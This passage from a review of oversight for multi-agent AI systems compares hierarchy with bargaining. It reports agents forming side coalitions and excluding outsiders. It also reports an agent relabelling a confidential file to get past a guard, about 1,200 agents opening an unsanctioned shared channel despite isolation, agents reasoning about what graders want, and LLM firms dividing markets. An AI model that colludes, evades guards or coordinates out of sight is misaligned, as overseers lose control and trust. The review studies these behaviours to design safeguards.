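1. *Declaration*: each agent states which place in the queue it wants, how many seconds it needs, and how many credits it bids.
2. *Reasons*: each agent explains why it should have that place and that much time.
3. *Private messages*: an agent may write to any other agent, which may reply or not.
4. *Ballot*: each agent ranks all the candidates, and a scheduler combines the ballots into a queue.

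Every agent that gets a place, first or last, pays its own bid when its turn begins. Kumar and colleagues told the agents to rank one another mainly by bid, but no rule forces them to, so a high bid gets an agent to the front only if the others vote for it.

In one round, three agents running on the model GLM-5.3 each wanted to go first for 120 seconds. They bid 250, 220 and 150 credits. The lowest bidder wrote to the highest bidder, offered to rank all three by bid, and asked for consideration in later rounds when their needs differed. The highest bidder agreed, and all three supported the same order.

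### Favours, promises and exclusion

Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 trajectories (records of agents' work) from eight models and sorted the agents' behaviour into 21 categories. Thirteen come from the study of negotiation, and eight describe rules for running a queue or a discussion, such as putting the shortest job first. They call ten of the categories *institutional* because the agents devised those practices themselves and applied them beyond the current round.

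Five of those ten matter most to an overseer. *Reciprocity* means conceding something now in return for a later favour. A *coalition* is an explicit arrangement between agents that covers future rounds. An agent shows *loyalty* when it gives up a better option to keep a promise to its coalition. An *exclusionary coalition* favours its own members over an outsider with a similar request. An agent *divides and conquers* when it tells rivals inconsistent things so that they can't coordinate. The table gives the share of rounds in which each behaviour appeared.

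| Model | Reciprocity | Coalition formed | Promise kept | Outsider excluded | Divide and conquer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 9% | 6% | under 1% |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.3 formed the most coalitions but excluded nobody, while GLM-5.2 formed fewer and excluded outsiders most often.

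Two GLM-5.3 agents, for example, agreed to alternate whenever their bids tied. They later tied at 350 credits, and the agent whose turn it was to give way wrote in its private reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." But in the messages that Kumar and colleagues print beside this reasoning, the same agent asks its partner to go second and tells a third agent that it is ranking itself first on its own ballot. Either the agent changed its mind during the round or the record mixes two rounds.

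Kumar and colleagues compare such alternation to *bid rotation*, in which firms take turns winning contracts. Agents that agree to take turns no longer need to outbid each other. If each bid 50 credits instead of 350, their bids would no longer reflect how much the time was worth to them. These two agents still bid the full amount and used their agreement only to settle the tie.

Some agents gave way without a deal. One GLM-5.2 agent had the highest bid, 300 credits, but let a rival that had bid 250 go first, because the rival would have run out of time if delayed by more than 0.7 seconds. This concession depended on the rival saying how much time it had left. Kumar and colleagues describe that information as private and say they told agents not to disclose it, yet agents disclose it in several of the published exchanges. The other agents could not check such a claim, so an agent could have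 moved up the queue by inventing a deadline.

An exclusionary coalition could do serious harm in the release system even if it never discussed a release. Suppose Builder, Guard and Budget share one test computer. If Builder and Budget always rank each other ahead of Guard, Guard's security tests may not have run by the time the release is due, and the release manager would have to decide without the results.

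### Memory and model

An agent has reason to return a favour only if someone remembers it. When Kumar and colleagues removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, reciprocity fell from 18% of rounds to zero, coalitions from 27% to zero, and kept promises from 6% to zero. This supports the idea that an overseer can prevent side deals by resetting modules' memories, though the comparison covers only one model. Resetting memory would also make long tasks harder, because agents need it to keep track of their own work.

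Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models show more institutional behaviour than older or smaller ones. More thinking time did not produce this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, which used a wider range of arguments at its highest reasoning setting but still formed no coalitions.

The effect of a model's age is harder to establish. Kimi K2.6 was the only large model that formed no coalitions. Its successor, Kimi K3, is both newer and more than twice its size, so comparing the two can't separate age from size. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out about two months apart, are about the same size and behaved similarly. Size can't be the whole explanation, because both GLM models are smaller than Kimi K2.6. Differences in training may matter more than age or size, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

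The deals also tended to break down as runs went on, with agents relying less on favours and more on high bids. The median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last for GLM-5.3, and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. The experiment's design may have encouraged this. After each program, the agents wrote reports that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task. No agent completed its first program, so every strategy, including keeping promises, would have looked like a failure.

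### What happened to the richer agent

In another version, one agent received 500 more credits than the others for each program. Five equal agents should each win first place about 20% of the time. The table shows how often the richer agent won, depending on how much of its budget remained.

| Budget remaining | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 84% |
| One third to two thirds | 25% | 33% |
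| Less than one third | 11% | 53% |
| All rounds | 34% | 73% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily early and then lost its lead. But it won 34% of all its rounds, and its advantage returned with each new budget.

The advantage lasted with GPT-5.6 Luna. While the richer Luna agent had most of its budget, it bid 1,136 credits on average, more than any rival's entire budget of 1,000. Kumar and colleagues' figures seem to contradict their claim that it rarely ran low on credits. It had less than a third of its budget left in 17 of 64 rounds (27%), compared with 28 of 134 (21%) for the GLM-5.3 agent. The 33% in the table comes from only three rounds.

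GLM-5.3 agents under time pressure lowered their average bid from 101 credits on the first program to 70 by the third, while agents with time to spare raised theirs from 46 to 225. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agents under pressure had learned to recognise when too little time remained to finish. Bidding less frees the computer for others, but the person who assigned the task may have wanted the agent to keep trying.

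### Who counted the promises?

The percentages depend on what counts as a coalition or a promise. Kumar and colleagues gave a language model the trajectories and literature on economics and game theory, and asked it to classify what the agents wrote. It produced more than 30 categories, which the researchers reviewed and reduced to 21. A model working from that literature is likely to find the kinds of behaviour economists already describe, and may miss kinds peculiar to AI. Three language models then judged which categories each round belonged to. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the models studied.

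Some published examples suggest the judges applied the labels generously. The round with bids of 250, 220 and 150 is presented as coalition formation, although the lowest bidder gave up only a place it was about to lose, in return for a vague promise. In another example, an agent kept a promise in its ballot while expecting the combined vote to give it the place it wanted anyway. One GLM-5.3 round illustrates reciprocity, loyalty and rule-making, so adding the categories together counts some behaviour more than once.

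The instruction to treat bids as primary is useful because it means that agents who rank one another on other grounds are not just filling a gap in their instructions. The GLM-5.2 agent that gave way to a lower bidder did override price. But many of the published rules deal with ties, which the instruction did not cover. One group of Kimi K3 agents ranked by price and used shorter turn, then nearer deadline, and finally seniority to break ties.

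Kumar and colleagues also told the agents that they might negotiate with the same workers many times, which gave them a reason to care about their reputations. The published prompts don't include the ones for private messages, where agents made many of their deals, so it is hard to judge how spontaneous the deals were. Some GLM-5.3 agents suspected they were being tested and, when they had no time left, reasoned about what the graders probably wanted to see.

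The study shows what agents do when they bargain, but not whether their deals helped or harmed the group. Kumar and colleagues say that finding out would require measuring how the deals affected progress and missed deadlines, and comparing the results with those of a central scheduler. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether a hierarchy would have allocated the computer better.

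### Similar results from different bargaining

Good results can also hide how agents reached them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Language models and purpose-built statistical agents then played the same games among themselves.

Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, trading it for a green chip earns the seller 30 cents and the buyer 40. Each player proposes three trades. The researchers compared the group's total gain with the most it could achieve without leaving any player worse off.

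In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of that maximum and language models up to 62%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The statistical agents did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions. They started with probabilities for the other players' values and ruled out any values that a player's decisions contradicted. They then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

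The three kinds of player bargained very differently. Statistical agents demanded a lot and were often refused. People made offers that looked fair, but other people still turned them down quite often. Language models made generous offers that other language models usually accepted. An overseer who saw only the totals could conclude that GPT-4o bargains like a person.

That mistake could matter when different kinds of module bargain with each other. A generous module does well with partners that are generous in return, but it might concede too much to one that always demands more. If Guard behaved like GPT-4o and Builder like a statistical agent, Guard might give up security checks it should have kept. Qian and colleagues did not mix the three kinds of player, so their experiment did not test this. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain harder.

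### Honest bids that no incentive explains

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, on problems with known best answers. In one problem, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One agent values A twice as much as B, and the other values B twice as much as A. Giving each agent all of what it prefers produces a total value of 400. An even split looks fair but produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

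When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, they averaged about 75% to 76%, roughly what an even split would give. Requiring a fixed format for offers raised Llama 4 Scout's figure to 83.5% but hardly changed Llama 3.1's. Albayaydh and Zhao also read three negotiations that their software had marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement.

The second test was a Vickrey auction, whose second-price rule makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. The item was worth 90 to one bidder, and the next-highest value was 65. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids that ranged from 75 to 100.

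Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an incentive to be truthful doesn't automatically make a model truthful. The conclusion is reasonable, but Llama 3.1's errors didn't change the result. Every bid it made was above 65, so it won at the same price it would have paid with an honest bid. If the next-highest value had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. The test is therefore clearer evidence of imprecise bidding than of strategic lying.

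Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is also ambiguous, because the model may simply have repeated the value in its instructions. Testing it in an auction where winners pay their own bids would help settle this. Bidding the full value of 90 there earns nothing, so a model that still did so would be bidding out of habit rather than in response to the incentive. An overseer would need to know which of the two explains the honest bids, because a habit could disappear when the company changes the model or the wording of its instructions.

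Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five tasks, which is closer to the release system than a two-agent negotiation is. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. They attribute the failures to flaws in the set-up as well as the difficulty of the problem, so the result is weak evidence that language models can't bargain three ways.

### Training models to reach agreement

If models bargain badly, developers can train them to do better. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies received opposing personas, such as one that wanted to cut costs and one that wanted the best quality. They had up to seven turns each to agree on a plan for one of 1,100 invented dilemmas.

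After each turn, another language model judged whether the agents had agreed. If they had, it scored their plan from 0 to 5 on how well it increased everyone's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. The training method compared eight negotiations over the same dilemma and made the model being trained more likely to repeat what it had done in the higher-scoring ones.

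During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average length of a negotiation fell from about 2.3 rounds to 1.9. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent. A version that learned the same values without negotiating won only about 40% to 42% of such comparisons with the original, so learning good values did not by itself make the model better at resolving conflicts.

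Scoring a failure to agree as zero is risky for a safety module. Suppose seven of eight negotiations end in a mediocre plan that scores 3, and the eighth fails because one party refuses a bad compromise. The average score is 2.6. The training method divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation, which gives the seven agreements about +0.4 each and the refusal about −2.6. This strongly trains the model not to refuse, even if refusing was right. A Guard trained this way could become too agreeable and let unsafe code through.

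Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They did not measure how well each plan served the two personas' separate aims. In one of their examples, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants confidentiality and the other wants justice. The trained model's plan is to persuade the client to confess to the authorities. The plan includes the claim that this ensures the innocent person's release, but the original conflict remains if the client refuses.

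Both copies were also told to pursue the same broad values alongside their personas. Builder and Guard share no such aim, so the improvement may not carry over to them. The training also involved only two parties, so it could not show whether better negotiators would be more likely to form coalitions against a third.

### Coordination without permission

Researchers allowed the agents in the bargaining experiments to communicate. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a shared channel although the company meant to keep them isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions, such as HOLD and VETO.

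The incident matters for both arrangements because isolation imposed from above did not prevent coordination. A hierarchy may rely on isolation to keep modules from influencing their checkers, and a bargaining system may rely on it to keep bidders from agreeing on bids in advance. An overseer of either should look for contact between modules while the system runs, even if the design rules it out. Many of these agents shared an aim, so the incident is weaker evidence about modules with rival goals. Those modules would have less reason to help one another, though the coalitions in SCARCE suggest they might still have some.

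### Which oversight properties did the experiments measure?

The experiments directly measured only one of the seven properties, *truthful reporting*, and only for bids, because Albayaydh and Zhao could compare each bid with the value they had assigned. Kumar and colleagues counted claims that other agents could not verify, but did not report how many were false.

They also counted coalitions and found that removing memory prevented them in one model, which is relevant to *collusion resistance*. They did not test whether an overseer could detect a harmful deal or whether agents would try to hide one. The counts of exclusionary coalitions are also relevant to *minority protection*, but no agent had a safety goal that the others could override.

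The evidence about goal stability is even weaker, because Kumar and colleagues tracked how tactics changed from one program to the next, and an agent can change its tactics without changing its goal.

None of the bargaining experiments measured *corrigibility*, *error containment* or *traceability*. In SCARCE, software halted each agent at its deadline, so the agents could not accept or resist an order to stop. Nobody planted a mistake in one agent's work to see whether bargaining would spread it. The researchers could read private messages and reasoning, but they did not test whether an overseer could use those records to identify which agent caused a bad decision.

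## Can bargaining be kept inside rules set from above?

The agents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment made side deals that nobody had asked for. An overseer can let modules negotiate but restrict their deals by combining bargaining with hierarchy. In this mixed design, a higher layer limits what the modules may agree to, sets the outcome if they fail to agree, and penalises breaches.

A limit can change the outcome of bargaining without anyone choosing the new outcome. When Builder, Guard and Budget add up their utilities, a fast release scores 18, a staged release 17 and a full audit 14. If the release manager rules out any outcome that gives Guard less than 5 points, the fast release is excluded and the staged release wins.

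But this limit also gives Guard a new incentive to misreport its values. If Guard reports a value of only 4 for a staged release, the audit becomes the only option left. A limit that a separate test can check, such as a ban on releasing code with a known critical flaw, is harder to exploit.

### Flight routes under a regulator

When storms or heavy traffic close off airspace over the United States, airlines can submit several possible routes for each flight, and a central command centre picks one. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, simulated a version in which regional control centres negotiate the choice. Their goals conflict, because each centre wants less congestion in its own region and a rerouted flight has to go somewhere. Each round has four steps:

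1. Every centre proposes a complete plan, with one route for each flight.
2. The centres trade tokens until they settle on one of the plans.
3. A regulator checks whether any centre has promised more tokens than it holds.
4. If none has, the agreement stands. Otherwise it lapses, and the regulator changes how the centres must score plans in the next round.

In the trading step, a centre names the plan it currently prefers and promises every other centre a small payment if that plan wins. This makes the plan slightly less attractive to the centre that named it and slightly more attractive to the rest. If the centres start repeating the same plans, they reduce the payments and continue.

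Suppose the release modules used this procedure to choose between a fast release and a full audit. Builder goes first, the module whose turn it is promises one token to each of the others, and a token is worth one point of utility. After seven turns, Builder and Budget have promised Guard 5 tokens for a fast release, and Guard has promised them a total of 4 for an audit. Both outcomes are now worth 6 points to Guard, so it no longer has a reason to insist on the audit. The tokens compensate Guard but not the users exposed to a flaw that the audit would have found. An overseer should therefore exclude some safety requirements from bargaining.

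The regulator steps in only when a centre overspends. In the first round, each centre proposes the best plan for its own region. If only Atlanta overspends, Chicago must give Atlanta's congestion the same weight as its own in the second round. If Atlanta overspends in the first three rounds, Chicago must give Atlanta's congestion three times the weight of its own in the fourth. The proposals become more alike, so the centres have less to pay one another for. Im and colleagues prove that the overspending eventually stops.

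A tax setting determines how often the regulator intervenes. A higher tax makes each token worth less, so the centres need more tokens to settle a disagreement and overspend more often. The number of rounds can't exceed the tax setting times the largest difference in cost between two plans for any centre, rounded up. For example, with a setting of 0.5 and a difference of 9, the limit is five rounds.

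Im and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta centres and 30 flights, each with five possible routes. When tokens were worth most, 98.4% of runs ended in the first round, before the regulator could influence any proposal. When tokens were worth least, the final plan had a lower total congestion cost than the first-round plan in 90.3% of runs and shared the burden more equally in 79.1%. These percentages don't measure how large the improvements were.

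With a high tax, the total cost came close to that of a central planner, while a simple majority vote did much worse. Picking the first-round plan with the lowest total cost did only about as well as negotiation with a low tax. This suggests that the regulator helped mainly by changing what the centres proposed, rather than how they chose among proposals.

All the runs used the same flights and routes, and the centres always scored plans as the regulator told them to. A centre that did not comply could gain by overspending. It would pay nothing, because the agreement lapses, and the others would then have to give more weight to its interests. A module such as Builder could learn to overspend on purpose. Im and colleagues leave the study of agents that break the rules to future work.

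Their efficiency guarantee is also weak when one centre does all the overspending. The other centres then increasingly serve that centre instead of the whole system, and the proven limit on the loss is larger than any loss that could occur.

### Modules propose and humans choose

The air-traffic regulator influences the proposals but never picks a plan. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the researcher Eric Drexler describes a system in which people pick the plan, after some models have proposed a variety of plans and others have criticised them and predicted their effects. Other modules then carry out the chosen plan's separate tasks, and people can revise the plan as results come in. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans, decides and acts in pursuit of one goal.

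In the release system, Builder could propose a fast release and a staged one, Guard and Budget could assess both, and the manager could decide. Builder and Budget could not outvote Guard, because the three would compete to persuade the manager rather than vote.

The manager would still choose only from the plans it is offered, so the gap between formal and real authority would remain. Letting Guard submit its own plan would stop Builder from leaving out the full audit. The open agency model also depends on critics that do not collude with the proposers. Drexler has argued that designers can prevent collusion by using varied models and restricting what they remember and tell one another, but OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. The model is a proposal for organising a system, and no experiments show how well it works.

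### Records of authority

A human decision gives little protection if a module can change the record of it. Abdullah X (2026) tested this danger in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, the first paper from the POLIS research programme. In the test, a planning module works for an organisation called Alpha and holds a confidential file. It can give a job to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. Alpha forbids sending the file to Beta unless someone approves it or, in some scenarios, the planner first removes the sensitive content in an authorised way.

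Using Beta's specialist is worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it. Staying inside Alpha is worth between 2 and 10, depending on the scenario. The planner therefore never has to give up more than one point to follow the rule.

X tested six sets of rules with four language models on 96 scenarios, for 384 runs per set. Under two of the sets, a *guard* (a program outside the language model) blocked actions that its records did not allow.

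| Rules | Runs with a violation | Runs completed without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

The first row shows how often the planner chose the forbidden route when that route looked best. It does not measure disobedience, because nobody had told the planner about the ban. Violations rose from 0% when staying inside Alpha was worth 10 points to 20.8% when it was worth 2.

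All 22 failures of the label-checking guard occurred in one kind of scenario, where an ordinary step such as relabelling the file could change its displayed permission to "allowed". Alpha had not lifted the ban, but the guard could not detect this. In one run, the model DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the ban blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the failures and Mistral Small 4 for the remaining four, while two other models had none. X created this loophole to see whether models would use it. The instructions also identified the record the guard checked, which may have made the loophole easier to find.

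The more reliable guard checked the original restriction and whether an authorised step had since lifted it. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of these the planner then finished the job without a violation. With the detailed written rule, the planner made no forbidden attempts. Both methods ended with no violations, but the written rule works only while the planner follows it, whereas the guard also works on a planner that keeps attempting forbidden actions. An overseer of modules like Builder would do well to use both.

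The results do not show whether written rules are better or worse than guards, because the detailed rule included an explanation that relabelling a file doesn't lift its restriction, and the label-checking guard's instructions did not.

Suppose the release company lets urgent repairs skip the security audit. Builder could label a new feature an urgent repair, and a guard that checked only the label would let it through. A better guard would check who declared the repair urgent and whether the release manager had authorized them to do so.

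Only the planner made decisions in these runs. Once it chose a specialist, the software marked the job as done, so the experiment did not test bargaining or conflict between modules. The tasks were artificial and at most six actions long, and all the evidence comes from one research programme. There were no violations in 384 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%.

A separate experiment in the same paper did involve several decision-makers. Four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing power, and the software reduced any request above 30 to 30. Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 once they could see the limit. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to serve their own interests, and from 2 to 16 among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare. Publishing a limit can therefore lead even well-meaning agents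 to request more than they need, but an added instruction to request only what the task needed brought both figures to zero.

### Written and enforced rules against collusion

The detailed written rule banned an easily recognised act, but collusion between sellers is harder to ban because it can develop through many small decisions that each look innocent. Pricing programs may not even need to communicate to collude. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by about 36% in areas with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

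*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of collusion called *market division*. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products, one of them more cheaply than its rival could. In every round the firms chose how much to produce, and the price of a product fell as its total output rose. The firms could compete in both products, or each could leave one product to the other.

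An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, on which this one builds, shows why collusion is tempting. Each product cost one firm 40 per unit and the other firm 50, and its price was 100 minus half the total output of that product. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price of each product is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell at 70 and earn it 1,800 per round. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, while buyers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63.

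Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty will deter collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is at least as large as the gain. With a 25% chance, the penalty for a gain of 356 would have to be about 1,422. But this formula includes only one round's gain. If detection takes five rounds, the firms keep five rounds of extra profit, and the penalty has to be about five times as large.

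The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program checked the public record of quantities, prices and market shares for signs of market division. It could warn, then fine, then suspend a firm that showed them, and the firm could later return to good standing. The program never changed a firm's output. It could take only the steps listed in a published rules file, and it recorded each one in a log that allowed additions but no changes.

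The enforced rules reduced the average collusion score from 3.1 without rules to 1.8, on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% (45 runs) to 5.6% (5 runs). The written ban made no reliable difference.

This looks like the opposite of the POLIS result, in which a written rule worked perfectly. This may be partly because the POLIS planner had less to gain by breaking the rule. It could still earn 9 points instead of 10 by following it, whereas a firm that gave up market division would lose about a fifth of its profit. The POLIS rule also specified the exact step to avoid, while a firm obeying a ban on market division has to judge when ordinary specialisation becomes collusion. The two experiments used different models as well, so neither explanation is certain.

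The main results measure how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became. The enforcing program punished firms based on the same kind of evidence, so they may partly have learned to avoid looking collusive. The fines could work because the firms had instructions to maximise profit, an aim Guard does not have.

### Agents that write some of the rules

In *AgentCity* (2026), Ruan and Zhang propose a system in which agents with different owners write some of their own rules. The agents vote on how to divide up work, and their decisions become *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public record that no single participant can alter). Ordinary software then carries out the work within those contracts. Humans act as judges and can freeze operations, punish an agent's owner and amend the basic rules.

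The rules have three levels. The top level contains the system's purpose and hard limits, and the middle level sets the procedures for voting, doing the work and judging disputes. Humans write both of these levels, and agents cannot change them. Agents write only the bottom level, which covers matters such as who does which task, by when and for how much money.

A proposal needs five sponsors, and at least 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Each voter ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head contests is chosen if it passes an automatic check against the higher rules. In the release example, a fast release would win, as it does under a simple majority vote. Guard's protection would have to come from a rule written by humans, such as a ban on releasing code that has failed a security test.

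The software also searches for voting blocs by looking for agents with unusually similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang concede that it may miss small blocs and those that coordinate only on important votes. It might also flag agents that aren't coordinating, since copies of one model could rank the options alike on their own.

Ruan and Zhang plan to test the design with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc. They predict that the software will detect at least 80% of blocs of five or more within two rounds of voting. They had not yet chosen the main language model when they described the experiment, so the 80% figure is only a target.

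AgentCity's way of assigning responsibility is useful even without the blockchain. Every agent has a registered human owner, who also owns any agent it creates. Owners put down a deposit and can lose part of it if their agents break the rules, so the penalty falls on someone it affects. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can dismiss or sue an AI agent as they could an employee.

Holding owners responsible is not always enough. A rich owner may accept the loss and continue until someone intervenes. And if the release modules all obey a limit that the manager set too low, punishing Builder's owner would not address the cause. Reid and colleagues recommend naming a responsible party for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out, and for the safeguards around it. In this case, whoever set the limit would be responsible.

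### What can an overseer enforce?

Whether bargaining can be kept inside rules set from above depends on who controls the modules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three *governance tiers* by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What one organisation can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | Goals, permissions, records and shutdown throughout the system |
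| Federated | Several organisations share an agreement | Full control over its own agents, and the agreed terms over the others |
| Open | There is no common authority | Control over its own agents, and checks on whatever others send |

The release company has singular governance while it runs all three modules. Suppose it replaces Guard with an outside security firm's module. The manager can still block that module's access or ignore its advice, but can reset its memory, rewrite its goal or read its complete logs only if the company's contract with the firm allows it.

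A company can also leave the singular tier without noticing. Its customer-service agent may be designed for human customers, but if a customer sends an agent instead, the conversation includes an agent the company doesn't govern.

Under federated governance, a written agreement can define acceptable conduct, assign liability and set out how the parties will resolve disputes. Shared infrastructure can enforce some terms directly, for example by rejecting badly formatted messages or limiting how much of a resource each agent uses. But agents that share a format can still interpret the same data differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the record as an order for 18 crates for 3 July.

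Relying on each organisation to restrain its own agents works badly when organisations compete for a shared resource, because those that hold back lose out. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend enforced quotas, prices or automatic cut-offs. They add that participants should not know exactly what triggers a cut-off, because their agents may then learn to stay just below the threshold.

That advice conflicts with the published rules in *Institutional AI*, which let everyone check that the enforcing program treats firms as promised. The requests for exactly 30 units in the POLIS experiment show that revealing a limit can have a downside. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties, keep the exact detection thresholds secret, and let an independent auditor inspect them.

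Stopping agents is also harder when they work across organisations. A company can halt its own agents, but it can't on its own cancel an order they have placed or recover data they have sent. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment, and agreeing on a period in which either side can cancel.

### Oversight under European law

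The European Union's AI Act will make some forms of oversight compulsory. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
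- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

The safeguards must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

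An internal tool for releasing software would probably not count as high-risk. But if a company used bargaining modules to select job applicants, setting the terms of the bargain would probably not be enough to comply, because Article 14 calls for people who can override or reverse a particular result. The air-traffic regulator, for example, has no such power. The safe stop is easier to provide if the system halts by default when the modules don't agree.

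Article 14 places the design duty on a system's provider, which is easy to identify when one company supplies all the modules. If modules from four organisations negotiate a result together, the provider's identity is less clear, so the organisations would do well to settle it in their agreement.

### Who writes the rules?

Mixed designs differ in how much they leave to the modules, but somebody always has to write the rules. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on research into human organisations to propose seven principles for doing this:

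- *Reciprocity*: those who benefit from a shared resource also contribute to it.
- *Accountable authority*: those with power explain their decisions, and others can appeal.
- *Separate functions*: the same module does not both produce work and judge it.
- *Independent views*: reviewers use different models where possible and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
- *Correction*: the system rewards those who find errors and keeps past decisions open to revision.
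- *Human direction*: people set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents decide how to pursue the goals.
- *Adaptation*: people monitor how the rules work in practice and revise them.

Törnberg treats these principles as hypotheses, because what works for people may not work for agents that can be copied or replaced at will. He proposes giving similar groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. His main example is science, and he runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies several of the principles. He describes how the journal works but presents no evidence yet that it produces better science.

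One objection is that whoever writes the rules is again at the top of a hierarchy, and the designs in this section largely support it. The air-traffic regulator sets the tax and tells the centres how to score their proposals. Ruan and Zhang say that AgentCity can align agents with human intent without top-down rules, yet humans write the two levels of rules that matter most. Törnberg accepts that humans must have final authority over goals and risks, and argues that those who hold it should answer to the people their decisions affect.

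Even so, writing rules is a different job from giving orders. A manager who sets a limit on releases has to foresee which cases it will cover, rather than understand each release before approving it. Software can then apply the limit directly to every module, which avoids the losses that occur when instructions pass down a chain. But a mistaken limit can spoil every release until someone notices, whereas a mistaken approval spoils only one.

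Rule-writers also depend on others for information. If the manager reviews the limit once a year using reports from Builder, Builder can influence the next limit without breaking the current one. The manager would need evidence from outside the bargain, such as users' fault reports, and Guard would need the right to challenge Builder's account.
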